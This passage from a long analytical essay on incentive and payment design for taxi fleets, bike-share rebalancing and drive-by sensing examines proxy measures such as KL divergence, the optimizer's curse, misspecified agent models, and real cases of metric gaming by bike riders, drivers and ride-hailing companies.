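Which proxy is closer to the real aim depends on what the sensors measure. If they detect potholes, one visit to a cell may be enough, so two empty cells would mean two unexamined neighbourhoods. If they measure pollution, which varies smoothly, and their readings are noisy, a second reading in a visited cell may be more useful than a first reading in an empty one, because the map-maker can estimate the empty cell from its neighbours. If they detect free parking spaces, the time since the last taxi passed is what matters.

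In *A survey of urban drive-by sensing*, Ji, Han and Liu (2023) recommend choosing the measure to suit the application. Of the 22 studies they classify, 15 count visits, six measure the time between visits, and only iLOCuS uses the distance from a target distribution.

Xu, Chen and colleagues don't report the accuracy of the pollution map, which would have been a more direct test. They judge data quality only by KL divergence, so their experiments show how well the system optimises the proxy, but not whether the air-quality data improved.

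### Does a better score give a better map?

Some of the same researchers later measured map accuracy in *QUIDS* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025). They put sensors in 29 taxis for two months and used the data to simulate 200 taxis, with a budget of $400 per ten-minute period. They added realistic errors to the ozone readings, reconstructed a map from them, and compared it with the original map.

Their score combines the two rival proxies: the entropy of the readings, which rewards an even spread, and the logarithm of the number of cells covered. Both give more weight to reliable sensors.

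Without payments, the score was 4.05. All seven methods that paid drivers raised it and also produced more accurate maps with each of three reconstruction techniques. This is good evidence that the score is a useful proxy, at least for distinguishing a poor distribution of taxis from a much better one.

The score was less useful for choosing among the better methods. QUIDS scored highest, at 5.59, while an auction-based method called VCG-MST scored 5.33. But with linear interpolation, the typical map error was 24.2 micrograms per cubic metre for QUIDS and 17.4 for VCG-MST. With Gaussian process regression, which fills gaps statistically from nearby readings, the errors were 23.9 and 13.4. QUIDS produced the best map only with the third technique, where the errors were 6.5 and 8.1. Zhou, Li and colleagues describe QUIDS as the best on every measure, but their table contradicts this.

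QUIDS had by far its lowest error with the third technique, so there is still good reason to use it if the technique can be chosen freely. But someone committed to linear interpolation would get a worse map by choosing the method with the highest score.

### A larger budget can change the best plan

The size of the budget also affects which places and vehicles are worth paying for. In a study of sensor fleets in Chengdu, Han and colleagues estimate that a sensor on a bus costs 50,000 yuan over three years, while a dedicated vehicle with a driver costs 300,000. Dedicated vehicles can reach places that buses and taxis miss, but the best plan includes them only once the total budget reaches about 1.5 million yuan.

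The budget at which dedicated vehicles become worth buying depends on the value of repeat visits to the same place. It is about 1 million yuan if repeat visits add very little, and about 3 million if they are more valuable. A planner with 2 million yuan therefore needs to know how much a second reading is worth before deciding whether to pay for access to the hardest places.

Jaimes and Dina found that changing the budget can reverse the ranking of two payment plans. They simulated 14 vehicles on London's roads and compared two ways of assigning detours with the same total target length. One concentrated the detours on a few vehicles, mainly those with low costs and unusual routes, while the other gave every vehicle the same target.

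With a budget of 5,000 units and drivers whose costs differed, the concentrated plan reduced the coverage penalty by 22.6 percentage points more than the equal plan. With 35,000 units, the equal plan reduced it by 9.8 points more. The concentrated plan kept assigning longer detours to the same few vehicles, until the detours were longer than those vehicles could drive.

Under the payment rule, more than half of the equal plan's drivers would have lost money by taking their detours, and compensating them would have taken an average of 42% of the budget. A platform that judged the plans by coverage alone would see the equal plan's lead but miss this cost. If it tested the plans only in a small pilot, it could choose the concentrated plan and then find that most of a larger budget went to detours nobody could drive.

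## Errors in the designer's model of the agents

A designer who tests payments in simulation relies on a second proxy, because simulated drivers stand in for real ones. Mguni and colleagues use simulation partly because experiments on real systems are costly. They assume that the designer knows the agents' intrinsic rewards, or has a good enough proxy for them, and that people's behaviour in strategic settings is close to a Nash equilibrium. The search over payments reduces the simulated drivers' divergence from the target, which can reach zero while the real drivers' distribution still differs from the target.

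### Drivers who want to be near home

Suppose a city has two zones, 100 drivers and a target of 50 drivers in each zone. In the designer's model, a driver in zone 1 earns 40 − 0.2n₁ dollars an hour, where n₁ is the number of drivers there, and a driver in zone 2 earns 30 − 0.2n₂. Without a bonus, 75 drivers work in zone 1 and 25 in zone 2, and all of them earn $25 an hour. With 50 in each, drivers would earn $30 in zone 1 and $20 in zone 2. In the simulation, a bonus of $10 an hour in zone 2 therefore brings the KL divergence from the target to zero.

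But most of the drivers live near zone 2, and finishing a shift there makes for a short trip home. They value this at $4 an hour, which the model leaves out. With the bonus, drivers move to zone 2 until

40 − 0.2n₁ = 30 − 0.2n₂ + 10 + 4,

which puts 40 drivers in zone 1 and 60 in zone 2. The real divergence is 0.020.

The bonus still helps, because without it 65 drivers would work in zone 1 and the divergence would be 0.046. But another 2.5 drivers go to zone 2 for every dollar an hour that the model omits. If the trip home is worth more than $5 an hour, the bonus leaves the drivers further from the target than no bonus would.

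The designer can catch this mistake before paying anyone, because the model predicts 75 drivers in zone 1 but only 65 work there. Adding $4 to the value of zone 2 makes the model fit and lowers the recommended bonus to $6, which is correct.

However, a good fit to present behaviour doesn't show how strongly drivers respond to money. Suppose each extra driver actually lowers earnings by 10 cents, not 20, and zone 1's advantage, after allowing for the trip home, is $3 instead of $6. This also puts 65 drivers in zone 1 without a bonus, but now a $3 bonus is enough to reach the target. A $6 bonus would leave 35 drivers in zone 1 and 65 in zone 2. The divergence would still be 0.046, with too many drivers in zone 2 instead of zone 1, and the platform would be paying $390 an hour in bonuses.

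### The best of 150 simulations

Even an accurate simulation can mislead a designer who picks the scheme with the best score. For the London road network, Mguni and colleagues ran 150 evaluations of the outer loop. If 150 reward modifiers were equally good and each score had an independent, normally distributed error, the best score would on average look about 2.6 standard errors better than the truth. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The optimizer's curse*. In their illustration with three options, the figure is 0.85 standard errors.

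This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law, and *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives its size when the candidates differ in quality. Leaving aside errors that all candidates share, the winner's score exceeds its true value by (1 − h²)σκ on average, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores, h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and κ is the 2.6 from above. If half of the variance is real, the winner's score is about 1.9 standard errors too high on average.

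More tests make the standard error smaller. In the experiment with 2,000 agents, Mguni and colleagues average each KL score over 100 tests. If single tests varied by 0.05 nats, these averages would vary by 0.005, and the best of 150 equally good modifiers would look only 0.013 nats too good. (This is a rough guide, because Bayesian optimisation doesn't try modifiers independently.)

More tests do little about errors in the model. As *Decision System Engineering* (2026) points out, when options carry different biases, picking the best-scoring one selects for bias as well as noise. Suppose all 150 schemes have a true divergence of 0.10, and mistakes in the model typically shift their scores by 0.02 in either direction, on top of the 0.005 of noise. The best scheme will score about 0.045, or about 0.047 with ten times as many tests. The winner is likely to be a scheme whose low score depends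 on the model's mistakes, such as one that sends drivers to a zone whose drawbacks the model omits.

An inflated score isn't always harmful. *Valuing Winners* (2026) notes that someone who only has to choose among options can do so without estimating the value of the best one. But the designer needs a good estimate to decide whether the winning scheme is worth its cost, or better than leaving the drivers alone.

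The designer can correct for the noise by running the winning candidate again with new random numbers and ignoring its original score. Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods, which pull extreme scores towards the average. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, provide a correction that works even when the candidates' scores are related, as those of similar bonus schemes would be.

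None of these remedies can detect a mistake that the simulator repeats in every run. Detecting one requires a trial with real drivers, but the trial can reintroduce some of the same bias if the platform adopts only schemes that look better than the status quo. According to *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, if a scheme is actually worse than the status quo by one standard error of the trial and still passes, the trial overstates its effect by 1.53 standard errors on average.

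### One bonus, two stable outcomes

Suppose now that the designer's original two-zone model is right, so that a $10 bonus supports the target of 50 drivers in each zone. But riders in zone 2 have given up on the service and will open the app only if at least ten cars are there. If all 100 drivers start in zone 1, they earn $20 an hour each, and none of them moves, because a driver who goes to zone 2 alone gets no fares, only the $10 bonus. The same bonus therefore supports both the target and a state in which zone 2 has no cars and the divergence is 0.69.

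A simulation can easily miss the bad outcome. In the method of Mguni and colleagues, the simulated drivers start over for each trial bonus. If they begin by picking zones at random, about 50 of them try zone 2, find it worthwhile and stay, so the designer sees a nearly perfect score. Real drivers start from the zones where they work today, so the simulation should start them there too.

Liu and colleagues deal with multiple equilibria by adding a term to the agents' costs. This makes the calculation manageable, but real drivers' costs don't include the extra term. A designer also can't count on subsidies to remove the bad equilibria. *Subsidy design for better social outcomes* (2024) constructs games in which a limited number of subsidies always misses at least one agent, and two equilibria with different social costs remain.

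A larger flat bonus doesn't solve the problem in the two-zone city either. It would have to exceed $20 to attract the first driver, but once zone 2 was busy again, a bonus that size would draw 75 of the 100 drivers there.

Li, Zhang and Zardini (2026), in *Implementation-Based Incentive Design for Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand and Transit Systems*, design incentives without predicting an equilibrium. In their model, a city wants a robotaxi company and a public transport operator to run a particular combination of services. It promises payments that depend on what both operators do, so that neither gains by departing from the plan. If both follow it, the city pays each operator only what that operator would have gained by deviating alone. The paper gives bounds on these payments for Manhattan.

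A taxi platform could do something similar by guaranteeing earnings of $30 an hour in zone 2 and making up any shortfall. The first driver to move would then gain $10, and others would follow until zone 1 also paid $30, which happens with about 50 drivers in each zone. The guarantee costs $500 an hour at the target, the same as the flat bonus. (It also pays drivers who avoid work, which the next section takes up.)

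However, mistakes about intrinsic rewards do more harm under the guarantee. If drivers also value the trip home at $4 an hour, the guarantee leaves only 30 drivers in zone 1, compared with 40 under the flat bonus. Crowding in zone 2 normally limits how many drivers go there, but under the guarantee the platform covers their losses from crowding.

### The Lucas critique

In these examples the drivers follow fixed rules that the designer may have got wrong, but the policy can also change the rules. Lucas raised this objection in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) against economists who estimated from past data how people respond to prices, incomes and taxes, and then used the estimates to simulate new policies. He argued that the estimates reflect decision rules that depend on people's expectations, so they no longer apply when a new policy changes those expectations. He accepted that the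 economists' models forecast well in the short term, but denied that this made them reliable for comparing policies.

His first example is household spending. Suppose people spend 90% of the income they expect to last and don't react to temporary changes. If half of the past variation in income was temporary, spending in the data will rise by only 45 cents for each extra dollar of income. A government that uses this figure to predict the effect of a permanent tax cut will expect half the true effect. A platform that has only offered surprise one-evening bonuses has a similar problem when it introduces a permanent bonus, because drivers can plan their shifts around it.

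When Uber raised its fares, drivers at first earned more per hour and began to work longer, according to *Ride-Sharing Markets Re-Equilibrate*. But the higher fares reduced demand, so drivers spent less of their time carrying passengers. Within roughly two months, hourly earnings had returned to about their old level. A model based on the first few weeks would have predicted a lasting raise. Riders had shorter waits but were probably worse off overall, so waiting time is an incomplete measure of what riders want.

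*LLM Economist* (2025), which simulates an economy with language-model agents, applies the same point to taxes. Changing tax rates also changes how strongly people respond to them, so the best rate does not stay fixed.

One response to Lucas's critique is to let simulated agents learn new behaviour under each policy. *ADAGE* (2025) presents this approach as a way to reduce the problem, and Mguni and colleagues also use it. But simulated drivers can adapt only in ways the model allows. A simulation with a fixed number of drivers, fixed hours and fixed demand would miss most of what happened in the two months after Uber raised its fares.

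### Steering a crowd without knowing its rewards

The designer can also adjust payments to the real agents while learning how they respond. Widmer and colleagues do this for a crowd modelled as a mean-field game. The designer starts without knowing the agents' intrinsic rewards or how their actions affect their states. In each round, the designer sets a payment rule, the agents choose their policies, and the designer observes the crowd's distribution, along with the path and noisy rewards of one randomly chosen agent.

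The agents only have to be no-regret learners, who do nearly as well over time as the best single policy would have done. They don't have to see the payment rule in advance, and they may even coordinate. A more restrictive assumption is that the crowd doesn't affect where an agent's action takes it. This doesn't fully hold for taxis, because a driver in a crowded zone is less likely to get a fare that takes him elsewhere.

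The method works as follows:

1. The designer keeps a set of models of how agents move that are consistent with the data so far.
2. It finds the policy that would give the highest utility under the most favourable of these models.
3. It pays agents to follow that policy, with extra payments to cancel the estimated differences in their intrinsic rewards.
4. It updates the models and the policy when the observations of some state and action have doubled in number.

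Utility is high if the favourable model is right, and if it is wrong, the agents' movements provide the data to correct it. The infrequent updates give the agents time to learn each new policy.

For agents who use a standard gradient method, the total shortfall in utility after T rounds grows roughly as T^(3/4) at most. The bound on the average shortfall therefore shrinks roughly as T^(−1/4), so halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the agents instead have no intrinsic rewards and reach an equilibrium in every round, halving the bound takes only about four times as many. These are worst-case bounds, so the shortfall may shrink faster in practice.

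Zhang, Du and Dong (2026) point out in *A Controllability Perspective on Steering Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Learners in Games* that guarantees for no-regret learners usually concern average behaviour. Drivers who alternate between 70–30 and 30–70 splits, for example, meet a 50–50 target on average but never on any single evening. Widmer and colleagues rule this out by adding up the shortfall in each round. Their guarantee still allows evenings far from the target, as long as these become rare.

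The cost guarantee is weaker than it sounds because it is relative to an expensive reference scheme, which tops up every option to the highest possible intrinsic reward. In the original two-zone model, that reward is about $40 an hour. At the target, the scheme would pay $10 to each driver in zone 1 and $20 to each driver in zone 2, or $1,500 an hour in total, while the flat bonus costs $500. Widmer and colleagues acknowledge that cheaper schemes may exist.

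The theorem doesn't quite cover the taxi firm's proxy either. The theorem requires a limit on how fast utility can change with the distribution, but the slope of KL(P||Q) becomes infinite as a zone empties. A designer could avoid this by adding a small constant to every zone's share before calculating the divergence.

### Payments that reveal what agents want

A designer can also use payments as experiments. In the two-zone city with the trip home, 65 drivers work in zone 1 without a bonus, whether each extra driver lowers earnings by 20 cents or by 10. A trial bonus of $2 in zone 2 shows which figure is right, because it leaves 60 drivers in zone 1 if the figure is 20 cents and 55 if it is 10.

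Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang (2026) develop a systematic version of this in *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design*. Their designer alternates between payments that test the agents and payments that look best given the current estimates of the agents' preferences. The error in these estimates shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of rounds. The proof assumes that the game has only one equilibrium, that the designer knows the general mathematical form of the agents' costs, and that the designer is given the social cost to minimise. *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026) extends the approach to settings in which today's actions change the conditions everyone faces later.

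A short trial can mislead if the agents are slow to respond. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2025) explains that a designer can't measure a no-regret learner's preferences simply by raising a payment until the learner switches, because the learner also reacts to past payments. Instead, the designer plays a game against the agent, choosing payments to keep the agent's total reward low while the agent tries to raise it. At equilibrium, the payments exactly cancel the differences in value between the agent's options, which reveals those differences.

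The method needs a number of rounds that is polynomial in the number of possible combinations of actions. With 100 drivers and two zones, there are 2^100 combinations, or about 10^30, so the method isn't practical for a fleet of taxis. It also reveals only relative values. If traffic makes every driver worse off by the same amount in both zones, it doesn't affect their choices. The designer can therefore learn to predict equilibria but can't measure the drivers' welfare.

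Wei, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Active Inference via Incentive Design*, use payments to identify different types of agent. For example, a platform might offer a bonus that only drivers who live near zone 2 would accept. In the simplest version, with two types, the designer tries to *maximise* the KL divergence between the types' behaviour while keeping the cost of the payments down. KL is a natural choice because the aim is to make the two types statistically easy to tell apart.

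### Reaching a distribution that doesn't help

With these methods, a designer can start with a poor model of the agents and still bring them to the chosen outcome. That outcome may still not serve the real aim, because it depends on the utility or social cost the designer supplies at the start.

Suppose that without payments, 65 drivers work in zone 1 of the two-zone city. Waits are shortest with 60 drivers there, but the platform has chosen a target of 50 because of a faulty demand forecast. If each extra driver lowers earnings by 20 cents, a designer who has learned the drivers' preferences perfectly will pay a $6 bonus and reach the target exactly. The bonus costs $300 an hour and leaves the city ten drivers away from the best split, compared with five without payments. The $2 trial bonus would have happened to produce the best split.

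Widmer and colleagues also consider a designer who has to learn the utility function, knowing only the family of functions it belongs to. The bound on the average shortfall over T rounds then shrinks as T^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times as many rounds. If the utility were based on riders' waits, the guarantee would apply to the real aim, but the platform would have to measure those waits, including the waits of people who gave up before a car arrived.

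## Agents who create the imbalance they are paid to correct

The guarantee of $30 an hour in zone 2 also pays drivers who decline every request, and better information about drivers' preferences can't fix that. This is the adversarial form of Goodhart's law. The problem is worse if the payment grows with the imbalance, because agents can increase the imbalance first and then collect the payment for reducing it.

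Bike riders in New York have openly created imbalances that they were then paid to correct, and ride-hailing drivers in several cities may have done the same. In a third case, drivers and officials accused the ride-hailing companies themselves of manipulating a measure. As far as anyone has reported, none of these schemes used KL divergence, so they are better evidence about the design of payments than about the choice of measure.

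### Flipping bike stations

Citi Bike, New York's bike-sharing system, lets members take a bike from any station and return it to any other with a free dock. Every morning, commuters empty the stations near their homes and fill the ones near their offices. Since 2016, a programme called Bike Angels has given points to members who take bikes from crowded stations to empty ones.

The points are based on a measure close to the programme's real aim. In *Analytics and Bikes*, Freund, Henderson and colleagues (2019) describe helping to design the programme for Motivate, which then ran Citi Bike. For each station, they estimate how many people will find no bike to rent or no dock to return one over the coming hours, given the number of bikes there now. The estimate allows for demand that goes unrecorded while a station is empty or full. Adding one bike to a station changes the expected number by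 at most one in either direction, and the programme rewards rides that reduce it.

In the first trial, each station kept the same label throughout the rush hour, so some points went to rides that didn't help the balance or made it worse. Freund and colleagues used data from this trial to work out how often the labels should change. Updating them every 15 minutes was enough to reward exactly the right rides, and hourly updates kept more than 97.5% of the efficiency. But riders in the trial couldn't change a station's label by moving bikes, so the data couldn't be used to predict what they would do once they could.

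Maag (2024), in *The Hustlers Who Make $6,000 a Month by Gaming Citi Bikes*, a New York Times report, describes some riders who gamed Citi Bike's rewards for redistributing bikes. A rider could earn up to four points for taking a bike from a full station and up to four for leaving it at an empty one. Moving at least four bikes in a day tripled the points. At 20 cents a point, the most profitable ride paid $4.80.

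At 10 a.m. one Tuesday in August 2024, seven riders began moving bikes from a station on Broadway to another one block east. By 10:14 the first station was empty and the second was full. At 10:15 the points for moving bikes changed, and the riders earned the maximum for every bike they brought back to the first station.

Maag puts the earnings at $6,000 a month under ideal conditions, which would take 1,250 rides at the top rate, or about 40 a day. Mark Epperson, an actor who took part, told Fox 5 NY (*Lyft cracking down on Citi Bike riders cashing in big*) that he made $1,000 to $2,000 a month over the summer and that some others made $7,000 to $8,000. These figures don't separate flipping from honest work, which can also pay well. The top rider in September 2024 earned about $3,800 in 18 days, and Maag doesn't connect that rider with flipping.

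Lyft, which now operates Citi Bike, told Maag that fewer than ten riders had flipped stations. That is a tiny share of the programme's tens of thousands of members, but nine riders making $6,000 a month would cost $648,000 a year. For comparison, Freund and colleagues estimated in 2019 that getting the same benefit from trucks would cost over $1 million a year.

### Why faster updates would not be enough

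Person, in *My Grueling Quest To Buy A Switch 2 By Riding Citi Bikes*, attributes the loophole to the 15-minute updates. They made it much more profitable, but it would exist without them. Under the rules in Citi Bike's *Earning points with Bike Angels*, a ride in the wrong direction earns nothing, and the rider doesn't lose points for it. (According to Person, it does end a rider's bonus streak.)

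Suppose two neighbouring stations have 30 docks each and share 30 bikes. If one of them has n bikes, the expected number of disappointed people is (n − 15)²/15 above its minimum. This is 15 when one station is full and the other empty, and zero when each has 15 bikes. Riders now move all 30 bikes from the full station to the empty one. The first 15 rides remove 15 expected disappointments, and the next 15 rides restore them. If a point is worth one disappointment, the riders' total depends on the payment rule:

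| Payment rule | Points for moving all 30 bikes |
|---|---|
| Pay for improvement, charge for deterioration | 0 |
| Pay for improvement only, update after every ride | 15 |
| Pay for improvement only, update after all 30 rides | 58 |

Under the last rule, every ride earns as much as the first, which removed 1.93 disappointments. Instant updates would cut the total by about three-quarters, but riders could still earn 15 points each way for as long as they liked.

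Flipping works best between stations a block apart, where moving a bike helps people least. Freund and colleagues assume that someone who finds an empty station gives up, so they count disappointed riders at each station separately. But as a reader commented under Schneier (2024), *Hacking the "Bike Angels" System for Moving Bikeshares*, regular users can walk a block to the full station, which makes the empty one less urgent.

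### Lyft's response

In late August 2024, Lyft emailed riders it suspected of station flipping and threatened to remove them from the programme. Several stopped, at least for a while. But Maag reports that on a Wednesday in September, 22 of the 77 bikes at the Broadway station disappeared within four minutes, and 31 appeared a block away. For the next three hours, dozens of docks alternated between full and empty.

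Lyft's *Bike Angels Terms & Conditions* (November 2024) prohibit moving bikes between stations in a way that increases the points on offer, and prohibit a chain of rides that earns more than "a single ride of the same net effect on the system". A chain that returns every bike to its original station has no net effect, so it should earn nothing, as in the first row of the table. But Lyft has to detect the chain and withhold the points, whereas a payment rule with charges would make flipping unprofitable from the start.

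Person, writing in early 2026, reports that the points have also changed and now depend on both how many bikes a station has and how many it usually has. This makes it harder to earn points by creating a shortage in 15 minutes. But Person finds that some stations now offer points that don't match their current needs, because the points respond slowly to real shortages as well as fake ones.

Person also says Lyft replaced cash with gift cards and cut the value of 1,000 points from $200 to $150. Citi Bike's *Rewards* still lists gift cards worth up to $200, but Person exchanged 3,000 points for $450 after the cut. The programme was still running in 2026, when Van Pelt's *I Tried to Dethrone New York City's Greatest Citi Bike Angel* described 30 days of riding to reach the top of its leaderboard.

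### Drivers who go offline to raise the fare

Surge pricing gives drivers a reason to make cars scarce. *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility* (Schröder, Storch and colleagues, 2020) cites reports that Uber drivers at Washington's Reagan National Airport deliberately created shortages by switching off their apps, then switched them on again once the fare had risen.

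They analyse the incentive with a game between two drivers who compete for an average of D requests, where D is between 1 and 2. There is no real shortage, because two cars are enough. If only S cars are online and S is less than D, the fare is

base fare + maximum surge × (D − S)/D.

If one driver goes offline, the other is sure to get a passenger at the higher fare. The first driver then comes back online before the fare adjusts and competes for the remaining requests, which average D − 1. If both go offline, the fare reaches its maximum and they share all the requests.

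Suppose the base fare is $10 and the maximum surge is $5. The table gives a driver's expected earnings from one round.

| Average requests | Both online | Offline alone | Online alone | Both offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | $6.00 | $2.17 | $10.83 | $9.00 |
| 1.6 | $8.00 | $7.13 | $11.88 | $12.00 |
| 1.8 | $9.00 | $9.78 | $12.22 | $13.50 |

With 1.2 requests, each driver earns more by staying online whatever the other does, even though both would earn more if both went offline. This prisoner's dilemma protects riders. With 1.6 requests, going offline pays only if the other driver does the same, so there are two equilibria and trust between the drivers matters. With 1.8 requests, going offline pays whatever the other driver does.

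Schröder and colleagues doubt that a cap on surge fares, the response at the airport, is effective. If riders are sensitive to price, a cap can even make the problem worse. Suppose two drivers face two requests on average, and each extra dollar puts off 4% of riders. With a maximum surge of $10, a driver who goes offline alone expects to earn $9, compared with $10 if he stays online, because the high fare drives riders away. Both drivers therefore stay online. With a cap of $2, a driver who goes offline alone expects $10.12. The other driver then expects $11.04 if he also goes offline, compared with $11 if he stays online, so both go offline. The cap still limits the damage, since no rider pays more than $2 extra.

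To look for this behaviour elsewhere, Schröder and colleagues collected about 28 million Uber fare estimates in May and June 2019, for 137 routes in 59 urban areas on six continents. At the Washington airport, evening fares jumped repeatedly even though traffic was steady, and the jumps didn't follow the number of seats on arriving planes. Most platforms don't publish how many drivers are online, so for the other routes the researchers used only the fares. They separated slow fare changes, which come from traffic, from sudden ones, which come from surge fees. Six other locations, in Warsaw, Montreal, Chicago, Chennai and New York, had large and frequent jumps like those in Washington.

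Schröder and colleagues acknowledge that the fares don't prove drivers caused these jumps. A burst of real requests could also raise the fare suddenly, and outside Washington they had no separate measure of demand to rule this out. Their strongest evidence for a common cause is a simulation with many drivers and constant demand, where drivers switching their apps on and off produced similar repeated jumps. The incentive is therefore enough to explain the pattern, but other explanations remain possible.

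### Companies that locked drivers out

In New York's dispute over driver pay, the city was the incentive designer and Uber and Lyft were the agents. Since 2019, the city's Taxi and Limousine Commission (TLC) has set a minimum that the companies must pay drivers for each trip. The minimum also has to cover drivers' waiting time, so it depends on the utilisation rate, the share of online time that drivers spend on trips. The lower this rate, the more a company must pay per trip.

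Suppose drivers spend 1,000 hours online, 530 of them with passengers, so the utilisation rate is 53%. If the company shuts drivers out of the app for 86 of the idle hours, the rate rises to 530/914, or 58%, without any extra rides. Like KL divergence, the rate ignores scale. If the city wants drivers to earn $30 for each hour online, the minimum pay for an hour with passengers falls from $56.60 to $51.72. Drivers also earn nothing during the 86 hours, which no longer count as work.

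Uber and Lyft shut drivers out, sometimes for hours or days at a time. In his 2024 *Letter to Taxi and Limousine Commission on Utilization Rates*, New York City Comptroller Brad Lander raised concerns that the companies were doing so to inflate the utilization rate before the commission's annual review, and he requested the data to check.

Under the actual rule, the TLC calculated minimum pay as if the rate were 58%, as long as the companies reached at least 53%, according to *High-Volume Minimum Driver Pay Proposed Rules*, a presentation by the TLC's policy research director (Glynn, 2025). In the year before the lockouts, the rate was 53.3%, so a small increase in idle time could have put the companies below the threshold. The TLC had set the threshold below 58% to discourage lockouts, but Glynn concluded that this had lowered drivers' minimum pay without preventing the lockouts.

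The companies said the pay formula forced them to restrict access. In Gothamist's *NYC bans Uber and Lyft from randomly barring drivers from working* (2025), an Uber spokesman blames the old rules for "perverse incentives", while the head of the New York Taxi Workers Alliance accuses the companies of gaming them to pay drivers less. Both sides therefore agree that the utilisation rate encouraged lockouts, but disagree about who was at fault. The companies' argument has some merit, because the rate also falls when more drivers log on than riders need. A company that must keep the rate up can try to attract more riders, but locking drivers out is quicker and more certain.

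The TLC changed the rule in June 2025, effective 1 August. Companies must now give drivers 72 hours' notice of a lockout. The proposal Glynn presented also barred companies from locking out a driver within 16 hours of letting him log on, partly to prevent "data manipulation", but Gothamist describes the final limit as a ban on lockouts longer than 16 hours. The new formula accounts for distance as well as time, and raised drivers' pay by about 5%.

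The TLC proposed to calculate the new rates from data for May 2023 to April 2024, before the lockouts began. Companies can't change what they did in a period that is already over. But in its comments on the TLC's *Proposed Rules* (2025), Uber called the dates arbitrary and objected that the TLC had chosen them retroactively and without notice. Announcing the measurement period in advance gives companies the certainty Uber wanted, but also a chance to manipulate the data.

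### Making a closed loop worthless

The bike riders went around a loop. They emptied a station and refilled it, collecting points for the helpful half and paying nothing for the harmful half. Drivers who switch their apps off and on do the same. (The lockouts are different, because a company gains by keeping the measure at its new value.)

A KL-based payment would have the same flaw if it rewarded only improvements. Suppose the four-zone city has reached its target, with 40, 30, 20 and 10 taxis, and the platform pays $1,000 per nat for moves that lower the divergence. Five drivers leave zone 4 for zone 1, which raises the divergence from zero to 0.018 nats. They then drive back and collect $18 between them. They can repeat this all evening, and the platform will record an improvement each time they return.

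To prevent this, the platform can assign a value Φ to every distribution of taxis, such as −$1,000 times the KL divergence, and pay the change in Φ for each move. (Φ is called a potential, but it is separate from the function that makes a game a potential game.) A move that worsens the match now incurs a charge. If a series of moves takes the city through distributions 0, 1, 2 and so on up to n, the payments add up to

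(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + … + (Φₙ − Φₙ₋₁) = Φₙ − Φ₀.

The intermediate terms cancel, so the drivers' combined pay depends only on Φ₀ and Φₙ. If the taxis end up where they began, Φₙ equals Φ₀ and the drivers as a group earn nothing, whatever route they took. This holds for any function of the distribution, including the negative of the expected number of disappointed bike riders.

The charges must apply to everyone who can worsen the imbalance. If Citi Bike charged only members of Bike Angels, a member's friend outside the programme could empty a station for free. Charging every rider would be difficult because, as Freund and colleagues explain, Motivate's agreements with cities required it to sell annual plans with unlimited rides. Deducting points would be easier, but it would not deter riders who have none.

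Agents must also be unable to change Φ. If drivers can raise the forecast for zone 4 by placing requests they later withdraw, the target changes between moves and the terms no longer cancel. Drivers could then leave zone 4 while its target is low, inflate the target, and earn more for returning than they paid to leave.

### Why the equilibrium stays the same

The cancellation that removes the profit from loops also limits what the payments can achieve. Suppose a driver stays in the city indefinitely and values a dollar next hour at γ dollars today, where γ is slightly below 1. Each hour, the platform pays him γ times the new value of Φ minus the old value, whoever caused the change. The total value of these payments to him is

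(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) + … = −Φ₀.

Φ₀ depends on where the taxis were at the start, so the driver can't affect it. The payments add the same amount to his total reward whatever he does, so his best response to the other drivers doesn't change. Since this holds for every driver, the Nash equilibria are also the same. If the four-zone city settles at 55, 30, 10 and 5 taxis without payments, that distribution is still an equilibrium with payments, and the target still isn't one.

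If the platform instead pays each driver only for the effect of his own moves, the terms don't cancel exactly for each driver, because other drivers change Φ between his moves. But drivers still return to the old equilibrium if they stay long enough. In the two-zone city of the previous section, for example, 75 of 100 drivers work in zone 1 without payments, and the target is 50.

Suppose the platform pays $10,000 per nat. The first driver to leave zone 1 for zone 2 receives $107, and moving all 25 drivers costs the platform $1,308. But KL divergence is nearly flat at the target, so the first driver to return to zone 1 pays only $2. He earns almost $10 an hour more there and recovers the charge in about 12 minutes. Others follow, each paying more than the last, until staying in zone 2 is worth more than the extra earnings.

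How far they drift depends on how long they plan to stay. Suppose every driver makes this choice once, works for a fixed number of hours, and then logs off without any further payment or charge:

| Hours each driver stays | Drivers in zone 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 52 |
| 4 | 57 |
| 40 | 70 |
| Indefinitely | 75 |

A one-off payment can outweigh lower earnings for an hour or a shift, but not indefinitely. To keep long-term drivers at the target, the platform needs to pay them for as long as they stay there, for example with the flat bonus of $10 an hour.

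### Do one-off users escape?

The table suggests that potential-based payments can work on people who don't stay long. For taxi drivers, however, this depends on letting them log off without a charge, which creates another loop they can exploit. A driver could enter zone 2, collect about $30, log off at once and start the next shift in zone 1. The platform can prevent this by charging him for logging off in zone 2, since that takes a car away from the zone. But the charge would roughly cancel what he received for arriving, so the payment would no longer give him much reason to go there.

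One-off bike riders avoid this problem. When a visitor leaves a bike at an empty station, the distribution improves and stays improved after the visitor has gone. The operator can pay the visitor the change in Φ without asking for it back, and the payment gives the visitor a reason to choose that station.

The same is true of regular riders if the operator pays them only for their own rides. Commuters recreate the imbalance every morning, so a Bike Angel can keep earning points for correcting it without creating any of it. If commuters paid for the imbalance they caused, their charges would cover those points whenever the bikes ended the day where they started. With unlimited annual plans, the operator has to cover the points itself.

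## What general results on misspecified objectives predict

The failures described so far depend on the details of taxis, bikes and sensors. Researchers have also proved general theorems about optimising the wrong objective, mostly with AI systems in mind. Several of these seem to rule out almost any proxy, but they tend to assume either that an agent can always gain from more of what the proxy measures or that the proxy is a linear function of behaviour. KL divergence fits neither assumption, because a city can't do better than a perfect match and the score improves less and less as drivers approach it.

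### What the objective leaves out

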